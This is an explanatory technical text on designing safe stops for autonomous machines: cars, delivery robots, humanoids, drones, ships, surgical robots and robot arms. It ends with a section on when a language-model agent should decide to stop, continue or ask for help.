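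A car at speed needs a category 1 stop, because if it lost power it would roll on, possibly without steering or full braking. Category 0 suits a slow delivery robot better, provided its brakes close when power fails. Schneider Electric, which sells industrial controls, defines category 0 as removing power from the actuators, so the lights and radio can stay on.

### Emergency stops and protective stops

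A person starts an emergency stop, usually by hitting a red button. ISO (1996) defined it as a function "to be initiated by a single human action". A protective stop starts automatically when a sensor or monitor detects a danger, such as a worker's leg near a robot arm. A robot that halts because its monitor detected an ODD exit is making a protective stop.

Microsoft's *Robot Safety Basics* requires every robot system to have both a protective stop and an independent emergency stop. ISO's standard for industrial robots requires at least one protective stop function that external safety devices can trigger, according to the OPC Foundation, which publishes specifications for industrial data exchange. An emergency stop does not replace automatic safeguards, as the robot manual *Robot stopping functions* (ManualsLib) points out.

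An emergency stop works only if somebody notices the danger and can reach the button, which is harder on a street than in a factory. A passer-by can catch up with a delivery robot moving at 1.5 m/s, but not with a car moving at 15 m/s. An empty taxi has no passenger to press a button inside, and a remote operator's command has to travel over a radio link that may be down.

According to Control Design, a category 2 stop is not allowed to serve as an emergency stop, probably because it leaves the motors powered and a fault could still move the machine. ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2015) exempts machines on which an emergency stop would not reduce the risk. This exemption could apply to a drone in flight.

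### How far ahead braking must start

A robot that must not cross a boundary has to start braking before it gets there. The stopping distance is

*d* = *v* × *t* + *v*² / 2*a*

where *v* is the speed, *t* is the reaction time (from the moment the danger is detectable until the brakes take hold) and *a* is the deceleration. Suppose that a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h), reacts in 0.5 s and can brake at 4 m/s². It covers 7.5 m before the brakes take hold and 28.1 m while braking, or 35.6 m in all. On a slippery road where it can brake at only 2 m/s², the braking part doubles and the total is 63.8 m.

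The car therefore has to start reacting at least 35.6 m before the edge of its cleared area on a dry road and 63.8 m before it on a slippery one, plus a margin for errors in its estimated position. If it started reacting only 35.6 m before the edge on the slippery road, it would cross the boundary at 10.6 m/s (38 km/h).

A map can show a fixed boundary kilometres ahead, but a car can react to a fog bank or a closed lane only once its sensors detect it. The car must therefore drive slowly enough to stop within its detection range. With a range of 50 m, it can drive at up to 18.1 m/s if it can brake at 4 m/s², but only 13.2 m/s if it can brake at 2 m/s².

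Bad weather often reduces both detection range and deceleration. In *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving*, Werling, Faller and colleagues (2025) describe the safety methods behind BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. They warn that treating rain and road grip as independent could understate the risk, because rain shortens the distance at which the car detects obstacles and lengthens the distance it needs to stop. If heavy rain cut the detection range in the example to 40 m and the deceleration to 2 m/s², the highest safe speed would be 11.7 m/s, about a third less than in dry weather.

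### Planning a stop before each move

In traffic, a car also needs somewhere to stop that nobody else will occupy. In Pek and Althoff's *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, the car works out an escape path before it accepts each new plan.

The car's ordinary planning software proposes a comfortable path based on what other road users will most likely do. The checking software then computes every position those road users could reach over the next few seconds without breaking traffic rules. It finds the last moment on the proposed path at which the car could still avoid all those positions by braking or swerving. It attaches a fallback path that starts at that moment and ends with the car in a state where it can stay safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place. The car accepts the plan only if the software can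 compute both the safe part of the proposed path and the fallback.

Pek and Althoff show by induction that this always leaves the car with a way to stop. At the start, the car is standing still and can stay there. After that, it always follows an accepted plan that includes a fallback. If the next plan passes the check, the car switches to it and has a new fallback. If it doesn't, the car continues with the old plan and, if necessary, follows the old fallback to its end.

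The car's safety therefore doesn't depend on how good the ordinary planner is. Pek and Althoff tested this with a planner that chose random speeds and swung the car from side to side. The test car, a BMW 7-series, still stopped in front of a foam dummy of a car. It avoided collisions in all 127 driving experiments, although the obstacles were dummies or simulated vehicles. A companion study, *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (Pek, Manzinger and colleagues, 2020), used a planner that ignored other traffic, and the car still followed only safe paths. *SanDRA* (2025) applies the same idea to a car whose manoeuvres a language model chooses.

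A checker that rejected too many plans would make the car brake constantly. To find out how often this would happen, Pek and Althoff ran the software on recordings of a person driving in afternoon traffic between Munich and a nearby town. On the worst of four drives, it could not verify 101 of 6,157 situations, or 1.6%. They judged that 47 of these were really unsafe, mostly because the driver was too close to the car in front. The other 54 were false alarms, 33 because the software had no right-of-way rules, 14 because the program that computes the fallback failed, and seven because another car had driven off the edge of the map. The longest unnecessary intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the car by 30%. That seems tolerable, but 54 false alarms in about 23 minutes is a lot, even if many came in clusters.

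A maker could use the same method to enforce a clearance by treating the edge of the cleared area as a wall. The car would then reject any plan that would leave it unable to stop before the edge.

The proof assumes that the car starts in a safe state and that the computed positions of other road users include everywhere they could go. *Hope for the Best, Prepare for the Worst* (2026), which uses a similar method for hidden road users, states both assumptions. Pek and Althoff also assume that the car detects obstacles as soon as they come into view. In their experiments, the planner could plan to brake at up to 4 m/s², so the car might be unable to follow its fallback path on a road that allows only 2 m/s².

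The guarantee, which Pek and colleagues call "legal safety", is also only that the car never causes an accident as long as others obey the rules. When the car brakes in its own lane, the software ignores the vehicle behind, because that driver has a duty to keep a safe distance. But drivers often follow too closely, and *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that a fallback manoeuvre may lead to a collision when others break the rules. Brettin and colleagues' warning about rear-end collisions therefore applies here too, even if the car that stopped would not be legally to blame.

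### The Simplex arrangement

A maker can also keep a stop available by pairing a complex controller with a simple one. In the Simplex architecture, a complex controller normally operates the robot, a simple controller can bring it to safety, and a decision module switches between them. *GURU* (2026) traces the architecture to a 2001 paper by Sha. Engineers first proposed it for trying out new controllers on safety-critical systems, according to *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025).

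*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simple controller only has to keep the system safe or make it safe again. A learned controller that steers a delivery robot through a crowd may be far too complicated to verify, but engineers can verify a short program that brakes in a straight line.

The switching rule uses the recoverable region *R*, which contains every state from which the simple controller can still reach safety. If *x* is the present state and Δ is the time until the next check, the complex controller keeps control only while

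Reach(*x*, Δ) ⊆ *R*

So every state the robot could reach before the next check must lie inside the region. Suppose the car from the earlier example is travelling at 15 m/s, checks ten times a second and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s². In the next 0.1 s it could travel 1.5 m and speed up to 15.2 m/s, from which it needs 36.5 m to stop. The simple controller must therefore take over as soon as the boundary is less than 38 m away. If it waited until the boundary was 35.6 m away, which is the stopping distance at 15 m/s, the car might not stop before reaching it.

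The guarantee holds only if the car starts inside the region, measures its speed and distance accurately enough, and can brake at 4 m/s². The switch must also work, and somebody must have verified the simple controller. On the slippery road, the takeover would have to come at 67 m. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) identifies the description of the recoverable region as the main constraint on a safe switching rule. The switch comes too late if engineers make the region too large, and the robot stops unnecessarily if they make it too small.

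BMW's level 3 system has a similar structure. According to Werling and colleagues, a "comfort channel" that combines data from all the sensors does the normal driving. Separate checks use the individual sensor channels, and if at least two checks find that the car has violated a safety constraint, the system switches to a fallback path.

Simplex protects against bad decisions by the complex controller, but not against obstacles that both controllers miss, which is likely to happen if they use the same cameras and recognition software. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) therefore applies the arrangement to perception as well as control.

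### Why the stop needs its own parts

A simple braking program is useless if it runs on the computer that has just crashed. The stop function therefore needs its own version of whatever could fail and cause the need to stop:

- **Power.** A second battery, or brakes that close when power is lost, lets the robot stop after its main supply fails.
- **Computing.** A small separate computer can order the stop when the main one freezes or produces nonsense.
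- **Sensing.** A water contact behind the front wheels can detect a flood that the cameras have mistaken for pavement.
- **Brakes.** A second brake with its own wiring still works if the first one jams or its cable breaks.

Not every part needs a duplicate. *Formal Verification of a Fail-Operational Automotive Driving System* (2021) examines a BMW design with a main channel and a fallback channel. Both can steer and brake, but only the main channel can drive the wheels. If the drive unit fails and stops producing output, the car only loses propulsion, which is safe in itself. If nobody takes over within a set time, the car performs an emergency operation such as slowing down.

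Duplicates help much less if the same event can disable both. Suppose that a robot has two stop channels, either of which can stop it, and each fails once in 1,000 demands. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in a million demands. But if a proportion *β* of each channel's failures has a cause that also disables the other, the probability that both fail is

*P* = *βp* + [(1 − *β*)*p*]²

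where *p* is the failure probability of a single channel. With *p* = 0.001 and *β* = 10%, the shared part contributes 0.0001 and the independent part less than 0.000001. The pair therefore fails about once in 10,000 demands, a hundred times as often as the simple calculation suggests.

The 10% is only an illustration. If 1% of failures were shared, the pair would fail about once in 91,000 demands. Reducing the shared proportion from 10% to 1% helps nearly as much as making both channels ten times as reliable. A third identical channel would help very little if the shared causes disabled it too.

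*Quantitative Evaluation of Common Cause Failures* (2022), a study of control systems in nuclear power plants, explains that a shared failure needs both a cause and a coupling factor, which lets the cause affect several components. In a delivery robot, the cause might be water and the coupling factor a compartment that holds both computers. The maker can remove the cause by sealing the compartment, or remove the coupling by moving one of the computers out of it.

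Copies of the same software are especially likely to fail together, because an error in one copy is present in all of them. *GURU* reports that such errors are the main concern about shared causes of failure in digital nuclear controls, and that the established defence is to use different designs. *Synergistic Simplex* recommends different algorithms or types of sensor for the same reason. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (2019) makes it a design principle that the main channel and its supervisor should not share causes of failure.

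Different types of sensor can still fail from the same cause. Werling and colleagues give a simplified example of a car that brakes if at least two of its three sensors detect a pedestrian. In 1,000 test encounters, the camera never misses the pedestrian, the laser scanner misses once and the radar misses twice. If the misses are independent, the car would fail to brake about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Supporting the same estimate by testing the car as a whole would take about 100,000 successful stops. But if a cloudburst blinded all three sensors in one encounter out of 10,000, the true failure rate would be about ten times the estimate, and there is a 90% chance that no such cloudburst would occur in 1,000 test encounters.

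### Watchdogs and lost connections

A frozen computer cannot send a stop command, so something else has to trigger the stop. A watchdog timer is a separate circuit that counts down and stops the robot if it reaches zero. The control software keeps resetting the timer while it is running normally. With a limit of 100 ms, a car at 15 m/s travels up to 1.5 m after its software freezes before the watchdog reacts, and the maker has to add this to the stopping distance.

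A simple watchdog can miss a partial failure. If the routine that resets the timer keeps running after the steering software has frozen, the timer never reaches zero. The software should reset the timer only after all its important tasks have finished in the right order. The watchdog can also send the software a small calculation and check the answer, which a program stuck in a loop is unlikely to get right. The watchdog needs its own clock and power supply, because the fault that freezes the computer might otherwise stop the countdown too.

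The same principle works for a radio link. The delivery robot sends its operator's station a test message every second and expects a reply within 250 ms. If it reacted to every missing reply, it would stop far too often. If 1% of replies go missing at random and the robot reacts only after three in a row, it will react without good cause about once in 280 hours of operation. Waiting for three missing replies delays the reaction by two to three seconds, in which the robot travels up to 4.5 m. In practice, replies tend to go missing in clusters, for example behind a tall building, so the maker would need to measure the pattern before choosing how many missing replies should trigger a reaction.

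How quickly a robot must react to a lost link depends on what it uses the link for. A remotely driven car has no driver once the link fails, so it must start bringing itself to a stop within a fraction of a second. The delivery robot steers itself, so it can finish the crossing it is on and halt at the next wide stretch of pavement, as its specification requires. A network failure can also stop a whole fleet at once, so a maker should avoid having hundreds of robots brake wherever they are, and perhaps let them finish short trips on quiet pavements.

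### Forged and blocked stop commands

An attacker might want to stop a robot that should be moving, or to keep one moving that should stop. Some defences against one of these attacks make the other easier.

If an operator has to send a stop command, anyone who jams the radio can block it. The usual remedy is for the operator's station to continually send permission to run, and for the robot to stop when that permission expires. Jamming then stops the robot, but this gives anyone with a jammer an easy way to halt it, as a thief might want to do. Near people, an unwanted halt is usually less harmful than a robot that cannot be stopped. The robot should also be able to make protective stops without any outside signal, so that jamming cannot disable them.

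The station can sign each message cryptographically to prevent forgery, and include a counter or time stamp so that an attacker cannot record a genuine message and replay it. The robot should also limit the damage a forged command could do. If a remote stop command starts the normal search for a safe stopping place, a forged one wastes time but does not leave the robot on a railway crossing. Operators still need a way to order immediate braking in an emergency, and the maker can restrict that command to fewer people. A command that stops the whole fleet could require two people's approval.

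A button on the robot needs no signature, because its purpose is to let any bystander stop the machine. Restarting the robot should be harder than stopping it. Some people will press the button for fun, which is a nuisance, but a button that only authorised staff could use would not help someone whose coat had caught in a wheel.

An attacker who has taken over the main computer may try to disable the stop function too, so the separate stop computer should accept no software changes from the main one. If a single update server can rewrite the software on both, one break-in there can compromise both. An attacker can also deceive the monitor without tampering with the stop function, for example by imitating satellite signals so that the robot appears to be inside its cleared area. Checking the satellite position against wheel sensors and camera images makes this harder.

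### How much redundancy is worth having

Extra parts cost money, use power, need maintenance and can cause new failures. Two stop channels also have the same trade-off as two monitors. If either one can stop the robot, unnecessary stops roughly double, but if both must agree, either one can block a necessary stop. Acting when two out of three agree, as BMW's system does, is a compromise, but it requires a third channel and a vote counter that can itself fail.

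Channels can also disagree about things other than whether to stop. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* found that safety reports from General Motors and Waymo described duplicated critical systems but gave little detail on how the cars resolve inconsistencies between them. The checking software also adds its own faults, such as the 14 failed computations in Pek and Althoff's recorded drive.

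A maker therefore needs a way to decide which duplicates are necessary. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) proposes working this out from the ODD. The method starts with the conditions the car will face, such as rain or fog, and the faults it might develop. For each fault, the designers decide whether the car must carry on with reduced performance or only make a minimal risk manoeuvre. The method then checks whether the remaining parts provide enough of each necessary capability, both overall and in each direction around the car. Only designs that pass this check are compared on cost.

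Ferreira and Fallahi tried the method on a computer model of an imaginary level 4 car with 18 components, including eight sensors, in six operating conditions. The original design had enough capability overall but failed the directional check in six cases. The worst was estimating the speed of objects ahead in fog after the radar had failed. When they required the car to stop after a camera, laser scanner or radar failure, instead of carrying on, the same hardware passed. The amount of redundancy the car needed depended on what it had to do after a fault.

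The rear camera was the only component the car could do without, and no two components could be removed together. Combining the functions of two similar sensors worked more often, passing in 130 of 192 cases. The cheapest design moved part of the rear laser scanner's work to the front one and cut the car's lifetime cost by 5.55%. The size of the saving varied across 5,000 sets of cost assumptions, but it never disappeared.

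Ferreira and Fallahi chose all the inputs to demonstrate the method, so these figures don't show that a real car could do without its rear scanner. The cheapest design also requires the car to stop after four of the five kinds of sensor fault, and the cost model leaves out towing, interrupted trips and idle cars. Those costs could easily exceed a saving of 5.55%, and each extra stop on a motorway carries its own risk. Failures with shared causes would also need separate modelling.

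A slow delivery robot can nearly always stop where it is, so brakes that engage when power is lost, a watchdog and an independent water sensor may be enough. A car that has to reach the hard shoulder after a fault needs backup steering as well as backup brakes. In either case, money for more redundancy is usually better spent on a backup that works differently from the main system than on another copy of it.

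## Robots that fall, fly or float

A delivery robot stays where it is when its motors lose power, so its maker can nearly always cut the power as a last resort. A humanoid needs its motors to stay upright, a drone needs them to stay in the air, and a ship needs its engine to hold its position against wind and current. A robot arm may need power to keep its grip on an object. If one of these machines makes a category 0 stop, which cuts the power immediately, it may move uncontrollably. It needs energy and time to reach a safe state before the power is cut.

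### Humanoids and other legged robots

A standing humanoid constantly corrects its balance. If its motors go limp, its knees and hips fold. A robot whose centre of mass drops freely by 0.6 m hits the ground after about 0.35 s, at 3.4 m/s (12 km/h). Locking the joints keeps the robot upright only until something pushes its centre of mass past the edge of its feet. A rigid robot 1.3 m tall, already leaning by 5°, then takes about a second to topple, and its head lands at about 6 m/s. Four-legged robots are usually safer to switch off because they are lower and drop onto their bellies.

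A humanoid that is still in control can kneel or sit before its motors switch off. If it lowers its centre of mass at 0.15 m/s, kneeling (a drop of 0.3 m) takes 2 s and sitting on the floor (0.45 m) takes 3 s. A kneeling robot's upper body can still fold forward when the motors switch off, so the robot should sit or lie down before it shuts down. It also needs clear, level ground. Sitting is a good response to an ODD exit or a low battery. It is too slow for a trip or a hard push, and once a fall is unavoidable, the robot can only control how it lands.

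In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained software to handle such falls on the Unitree G1, a full-scale humanoid. Fifty times a second, a small network uses the robot's tilt and joint positions to predict falls. When it predicts one, a second network takes over from the walking software. It usually pulls in the legs so that the lower body lands first, and keeps the head and hands off the ground. The predictor gave 0.41 s of warning and misclassified 0.06% of stable moments as falls. Another version gave 0.70 s of warning but misclassified 0.16%. Neither version gives the robot enough time to kneel.

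At fifty readings a second, an error rate of 0.06% would mean a false alarm about every 33 seconds if the errors were evenly spread. Each false alarm could make the robot throw itself to the ground. The errors probably cluster when the robot is unsteady, since the 0.06% figure comes from simulated runs that all ended in falls. The real robot raised no false alarms when the team pushed it gently.

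In more than 5,000 simulated falls, the peak contact force averaged 4,036 N when the walking software kept running, 3,138 N when the motors only damped the joints' movement, and 1,279 N with the protective software. The paper's headline reduction of 68% is relative to the walking software. Relative to damping, which is a more realistic alternative, the reduction was 59%. On the real robot, the protective software reduced the peak impulse (force added up over a short time) by 22% compared with damping. That is consistent with the 18% reduction in a similar measure in simulation, but the hardware tests do not confirm the larger reduction in force. The system works reliably only on flat or nearly flat ground, and Meng and colleagues note that stairs and ledges often cause the worst damage.

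Other researchers tested falls with the motors completely limp. In *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), limp falls did worst on all three measures of damage. Software not trained for falling did worse on two of those measures than holding a default pose. In *Unified Humanoid Fall-Safety Policy from a Few Demonstrations* (2025), a limp G1 had the highest accelerations and joint forces, with several peaks above 400 N.

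A protective fall needs working motors, so it is impossible after a complete loss of power. A maker can add a reserve supply that drives the motors for another second, or padding that needs no power. The experiments in *Soft Responsive Materials Enhance Humanoid Safety* (2026) included slips, trips and power loss on a real humanoid, the PM01. One or two hard falls without padding cracked its housing, damaged circuit boards or jammed its actuators, but with padding it had no visible damage after more than thirty falls in a row.

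However, all these experiments measured damage to the robot. Full-scale humanoids weigh 30 to 80 kg, and one that twists to protect its head could land on a child. The protective software in *SafeFall* cannot avoid this, because it senses only the robot's own tilt and joints. Until a maker has evidence about the risk to people nearby, it should keep them further away than the robot can reach when it falls, which is much easier in a warehouse than on a pavement.

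A draft international standard, ISO 25785-1, covers industrial mobile robots that balance on legs or wheels. ISO says these robots need active control to stay balanced, so they "could become unstable in the absence of power". According to the proposal for the standard, published by BSI, existing standards leave a gap because the one for driverless industrial trucks excludes these robots, those for industrial robots do not address the risks of moving around, and another does not cover industrial sites.

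ISO 25785-1 was still a working draft in June 2025, according to ISO. It has since become a committee draft under consultation and could still change considerably. Work on a European version began on 9 January 2026, according to *prEN ISO 25785-1*, a project page of the German standards body DIN. The public summary gives the draft's scope but no rules on how these robots must stop. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not apply to a humanoid delivering parcels in the street. A planned second part will cover integrating the robots into particular applications.

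### Drones

A multirotor drone stays up only while its rotors push enough air downwards. If they stop at a height of 100 m, the drone hits the ground about 4.5 s later. A fixed-wing drone can glide, which gives it more time but also carries it further.

Drones therefore have a series of increasingly drastic responses. A geofence, a boundary in the drone's software, should keep it inside its permitted area. If the radio link fails, the drone may hover for a few seconds in case the link comes back, then fly home. If it cannot get home, it lands where it is or at a site nearby. If it cannot land under control, flight termination forces it down, for example by cutting power to the rotors or opening a parachute.

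European regulators tie these responses to places through the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method for approving flights that are too risky for the basic rules. EASA's *Acceptable Means of Compliance and Guidance Material to Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2025), from the EU's aviation safety agency, sets out the zones:

| Zone or boundary | Response |
|---|---|
| Flight geography, where the drone normally flies | Standard procedures |
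| Contingency volume, the airspace around it | Contingency procedures: get back into the flight geography or land safely |
| Outer edge of the contingency volume | Emergency procedures, such as flight termination |
| Ground-risk buffer, the strip of land beyond that edge | The drone should come down before it leaves this strip |

A diagram from Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, lists returning home and landing at a site chosen beforehand as contingency procedures, and landing as soon as possible and terminating the flight as emergency procedures. A fault can trigger any of them before the drone reaches a boundary. EASA wants emergency procedures to start as soon as the drone reaches the outer edge, while in Britain the CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* requires them to start before the drone crosses that edge.

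The Swiss regulator gives formulas for the size of each zone in FOCA's *How to apply for an Operational Authorisation* (2025), which uses an earlier version of SORA. The contingency volume has to be wide enough for errors in position, the pilot's reaction time and the stopping manoeuvre. For a drone with rotors that brakes by tilting backwards at an angle *θ*, the manoeuvre takes

*S* = *v*² / (2*g* tan *θ*)

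where *v* is the speed and *g* is gravity. At 15 m/s and a tilt of 30°, that is about 20 m. A reaction time of one second adds 15 m, and FOCA's standard allowances for satellite, position-holding and map errors add 7 m. The contingency volume must therefore extend 42 m beyond the flight geography.

The ground-risk buffer depends on how the drone comes down. If the flight geography is 100 m high and the drone can climb at 5 m/s, the contingency volume reaches a height of about 118 m. A drone 1 m across that loses all thrust at that height while flying at 15 m/s lands up to 74 m away, according to FOCA's simplified formula, which ignores air resistance. With a parachute that opens in one second and lowers the drone at 5 m/s, an 8 m/s wind could carry it 203 m. The parachute makes the impact gentler, but the operator must check a much wider strip of land for people. FOCA also applies the highest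 ground risk in any of the zones to the whole flight, so a longer drift can make the flight harder to approve.

Flight termination deliberately crashes the drone somewhere the operator has already assessed. FOCA wants the trigger to be independent of the autopilot, so that one failure cannot both send the drone off course and disable the termination system. For the same reason, the trigger needs its own radio link or an automatic timer. Near large crowds and in some other high-risk surroundings, FOCA requires the chance of the drone leaving the contingency volume to be below one in 10,000 per flight hour. It assumes a failure rate of one in 100 for off-the-shelf drones unless the applicant has better data.

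### How return to home can fail

To return home, a drone needs its own position and that of its home point, a clear path, and enough battery. The *UA-1 PH2 DECISIVE Testing Handbook* (2025) describes a test in which the operator flies a drone out to a set distance and orders it home. The drone lands where it calculates home to be, and the testers measure how far that is from the actual starting point.

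Satellite signals often fail close to buildings. *SafeSpect* (2025) explains that a drone can then no longer hold its position and starts to drift with the wind. In a wind of 8 m/s, it could cross the 42 m contingency volume in just over five seconds. A controlled landing from 100 m at 3 m/s takes 33 s, during which the drone could drift up to 267 m, far beyond the outer edge of the ground-risk buffer in the example. Cutting the rotors would bring it down inside the buffer, so a controlled landing can be more dangerous than a crash when a drone has lost its position.

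A short loss of position can be harmless. In *Borrowed Eyes* (2026), a tiny drone received its position from a camera on a four-legged robot. When someone blocked the camera's view, the drone relied on its own motion sensors and made an emergency landing only if it received no position for 4.5 s. Once the view cleared, the typical correction was 16 cm. A 4.5 s delay suits a tiny drone flying near its camera, but a drone at 15 m/s covers 68 m in that time.

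The route home can also be blocked. Drones often cannot detect thin wires or small branches, according to *SafeSpect*, so pilots have to spot them by eye. After the link fails, the pilot may see the wire but cannot steer the drone around it. Climbing before the return avoids most obstacles, if the height limit allows it and nothing is overhead.

*Mission (Im)Possible* (2026) describes flaws in PX4, a widely used open-source autopilot. If the operator moves the home point during a flight, PX4 does not consistently check whether the new point is inside a no-fly zone, so a return to home can take the drone into one. In another case, when the operator paused a drone to avoid an obstacle, the drone could keep approaching it even though its mode had changed to "Hold". An operator's screen can therefore show the right response while the drone does something else, so the maker should test where the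 drone goes as well as which mode it selects.

A headwind on the return flight can drain a drone's battery. With an airspeed of 15 m/s and a tailwind of 8 m/s, a drone covers 2 km in 87 s. Returning against the same wind takes 286 s, more than three times as long. The drone should therefore turn back when its remaining energy falls to what the return needs plus a margin, rather than at half charge.

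A landing drone can also endanger other drones. *Robust Evacuation for Multi-Drone Failure in Drone Light Shows* (2026) points out that a base station cannot reliably predict the path of a drone making an emergency descent. It proposes estimating where falling drones are likely to go and moving the others out of the way.

### Ships

A ship steers by deflecting the water that flows past its rudder, so it loses most of its steering when it stops moving through the water. It stays afloat, but wind and current carry it along, and it may turn sideways to the waves and roll heavily.

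In 2026, the International Maritime Organization, the UN's shipping agency, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)*. The code applies to cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard. It took effect on 1 July 2026 but is not mandatory. Lloyd's Register expects a mandatory version to come into force on 1 January 2032.

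The Code gives each automated system its own ODD and the whole ship an "operational envelope", which describes the ship's capabilities and limits, including area, traffic and weather. If one system leaves its ODD but the ship can still operate within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state and may carry on. For example, a ship might lose one camera and still have enough working sensors for the open sea.

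If the ship can no longer stay within its envelope, it should enter a fallback state that its designers defined and assessed beforehand. This state should not create an intolerable risk or let the situation get worse. Depending on the risk assessment, the ship may need more than one independent fallback state available at all times. Under the Code, a ship that is outside its envelope and not in a fallback state is in an unsafe condition. Contingency plans apply when the ship goes beyond its fallback states.

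Under the Code, a fallback state can mean operating at reduced performance, and the ship's electrical supply should be able to sustain that state. The crew ashore or the ship itself should be able to drop the anchor. The Code allows drifting as a fallback state only if the designer shows that the risk is tolerable.

Near a coast, a ship that shuts down its engines could drift aground. Suppose it is 3 nautical miles from shore and the wind is pushing it towards land at 1.5 knots. It will run aground in two hours, perhaps before a tug arrives. If it can still make 4 knots through the water, it can head out to sea at 2.5 knots and be 8 nautical miles from shore by then. Anchoring could also stop the drift, but only if the water is shallow enough and the seabed holds the anchor.

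A ship needs much less power at low speed, because the power required rises roughly with the cube of speed. A ship that uses 10 MW at 16 knots needs about 0.16 MW at 4 knots in calm water, or 1.9 MWh over 12 hours. Strong wind and waves would greatly increase the power needed.

Drifting can still be the better choice far from land, particularly if the ship's sensors have failed. A ship that cannot detect a fishing boat ahead would hit it with about seven times as much energy at 4 knots as at 1.5 knots. The designers therefore need different fallback states for engine failure and sensor failure, and for coastal waters and the open ocean.

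### Robots holding a patient or a load

If a monitor raises an alarm while a surgical robot is holding an instrument inside a patient, the robot should stop its own movements but let the instrument give way slightly, as long as its force sensors and motors still work. The patient is still breathing, and some organs move by a centimetre or more with each breath. Locking the arm rigidly would stop the instrument from cutting, but the tissue would have to stretch by that whole distance. If the arm instead gives way like a soft spring with a stiffness of 100 N/m, a movement of 1 cm produces a force of only 1 N.

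Releasing here can mean letting the joints go limp or opening the instrument's jaws, and a maker needs to separate the two. Limp joints could allow the arm's weight to push the instrument into the patient. Opening the jaws frees the tissue, but if they were clamping a blood vessel, it may start to bleed. Withdrawing automatically is usually worse than either, because the instrument could tear whatever it is holding or cut something on its way out. A reasonable default is to hold still and let the surgeon decide when to open the jaws and take the instrument out. The staff need a way to do both by hand, since the robot may have no power.

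A robot arm carrying a box can usually freeze safely at first. Brakes that close without power can hold the arm up, but the gripper may lose its hold on the box. A gripper held closed by a spring keeps its grip after a power cut, which stops the box from falling but can also keep a hand trapped. An electromagnet drops its load as soon as the power fails unless it has a backup. A 10 kg box dropped from 1.5 m lands after about half a second at 5.4 m/s.

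A suction gripper loses its hold gradually after its pump stops if a valve seals the cups. Suppose the cups can lift 300 N at full vacuum and the box weighs 98 N. If leaks reduce the vacuum by 63% every minute, the cups can hold the box for about 67 s. Lowering it by 1.5 m at 0.25 m/s takes only 6 s, so the arm should set the box down instead of freezing and waiting for a technician. If somebody is standing underneath, the arm should hold the box still and sound an alarm until they move, or lower the box somewhere else.

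The same reasoning applies to a robot lifting a patient out of bed. Letting go would drop the patient and freezing would leave them hanging, so the robot needs enough reserve power to lower them onto the bed. A humanoid carrying a load could both fall and drop the load, so it may have to put the load down before it can sit.

### Safe states and the energy they need

The energy figures below continue the illustrative examples, with an assumed power draw of 500 W each for the humanoid and the drone and 300 W for the robot arm.

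| Machine | Safe state | Energy needed to reach it | Event that makes it unreachable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | Sitting or lying on clear, level ground | 0.4 Wh to sit down in 3 s | The motors lose power, or a fall has already begun |
| Drone with rotors | Landed at a site clear of people | 5 Wh to descend 100 m; 40 Wh to fly 2 km home against the wind | The rotors lose thrust, or the drone loses its position for too long |
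| Ship | Moving slowly under control with room to manoeuvre, or securely at anchor | 1.9 MWh for 12 hours at 4 knots in calm water | The engine or steering fails where the anchor cannot hold |
| Surgical robot | Instrument out of the patient, after a pause in which it holds still | None for the arm if the brakes close without power and staff can withdraw the instrument by hand | The jaws jam shut on tissue, or the arm locks in a position that blocks withdrawal |
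| Arm carrying a load | Load resting on a stable surface | 0.5 Wh to lower it in 6 s | The grip fails, or there is no clear surface within reach |

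## When a learned agent must decide for itself to stop

A watchdog timer, a water contact and a red button all stop a robot whatever its planning software is doing. Engineers can build a separate stop like this for any danger they can define in advance and measure. But a robot directed by a language model should also stop in many situations that can't be measured this way. Suppose someone tells a kitchen robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. Only the language model interpreting the instruction could detect that it is ambiguous, so the robot stops only if the model issues the command.

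Software agents depend even more than robots on their own decisions to stop. These agents are language models that carry out multi-step tasks by running commands, sending messages or operating other programs. A firewall can block an agent's connections and a permission list can block its payments, much as a separate brake can stop a car. But once an agent has permission to send email, a firewall can't check whether the agent is writing to the right person.

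### The stopping threshold

Whether an agent should continue depends on its chance of success and on what a failure would cost. Suppose that success is worth 1, failure costs *L*, and stopping is worth 0. If the chance of success is *p*, continuing is worth *p* − (1 − *p*)*L* on average. This is more than 0 when

*p* > *L* / (1 + *L*)

If a failure is 99 times as bad as a success is good, the agent should continue only if its chance of success is above 0.99. It should continue with any chance of success if failure does no harm.

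Stopping is often harmful too, for example when the delivery robot is halfway across a road. If stopping incurs a loss *s*, the agent has to compare the expected payoff of continuing with −*s*, and the threshold falls to (*L* − *s*)/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 99 and *s* = 10, it is 0.89. If stopping is as bad as failing, the agent should never stop.

Asking for help has the opposite effect. If a helper can always fix the problem at a penalty of *c*, asking is worth 1 − *c*, and the agent should act alone only if *p* is above 1 − *c*/(1 + *L*).

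| Loss from failure | Threshold if stopping is free | Threshold if stopping costs 10 | Threshold if reliable help costs 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Always continue | 0.5 |
| 9 | 0.9 | Always continue | 0.95 |
| 99 | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.995 |
| 999 | 0.999 | 0.989 | 0.9995 |

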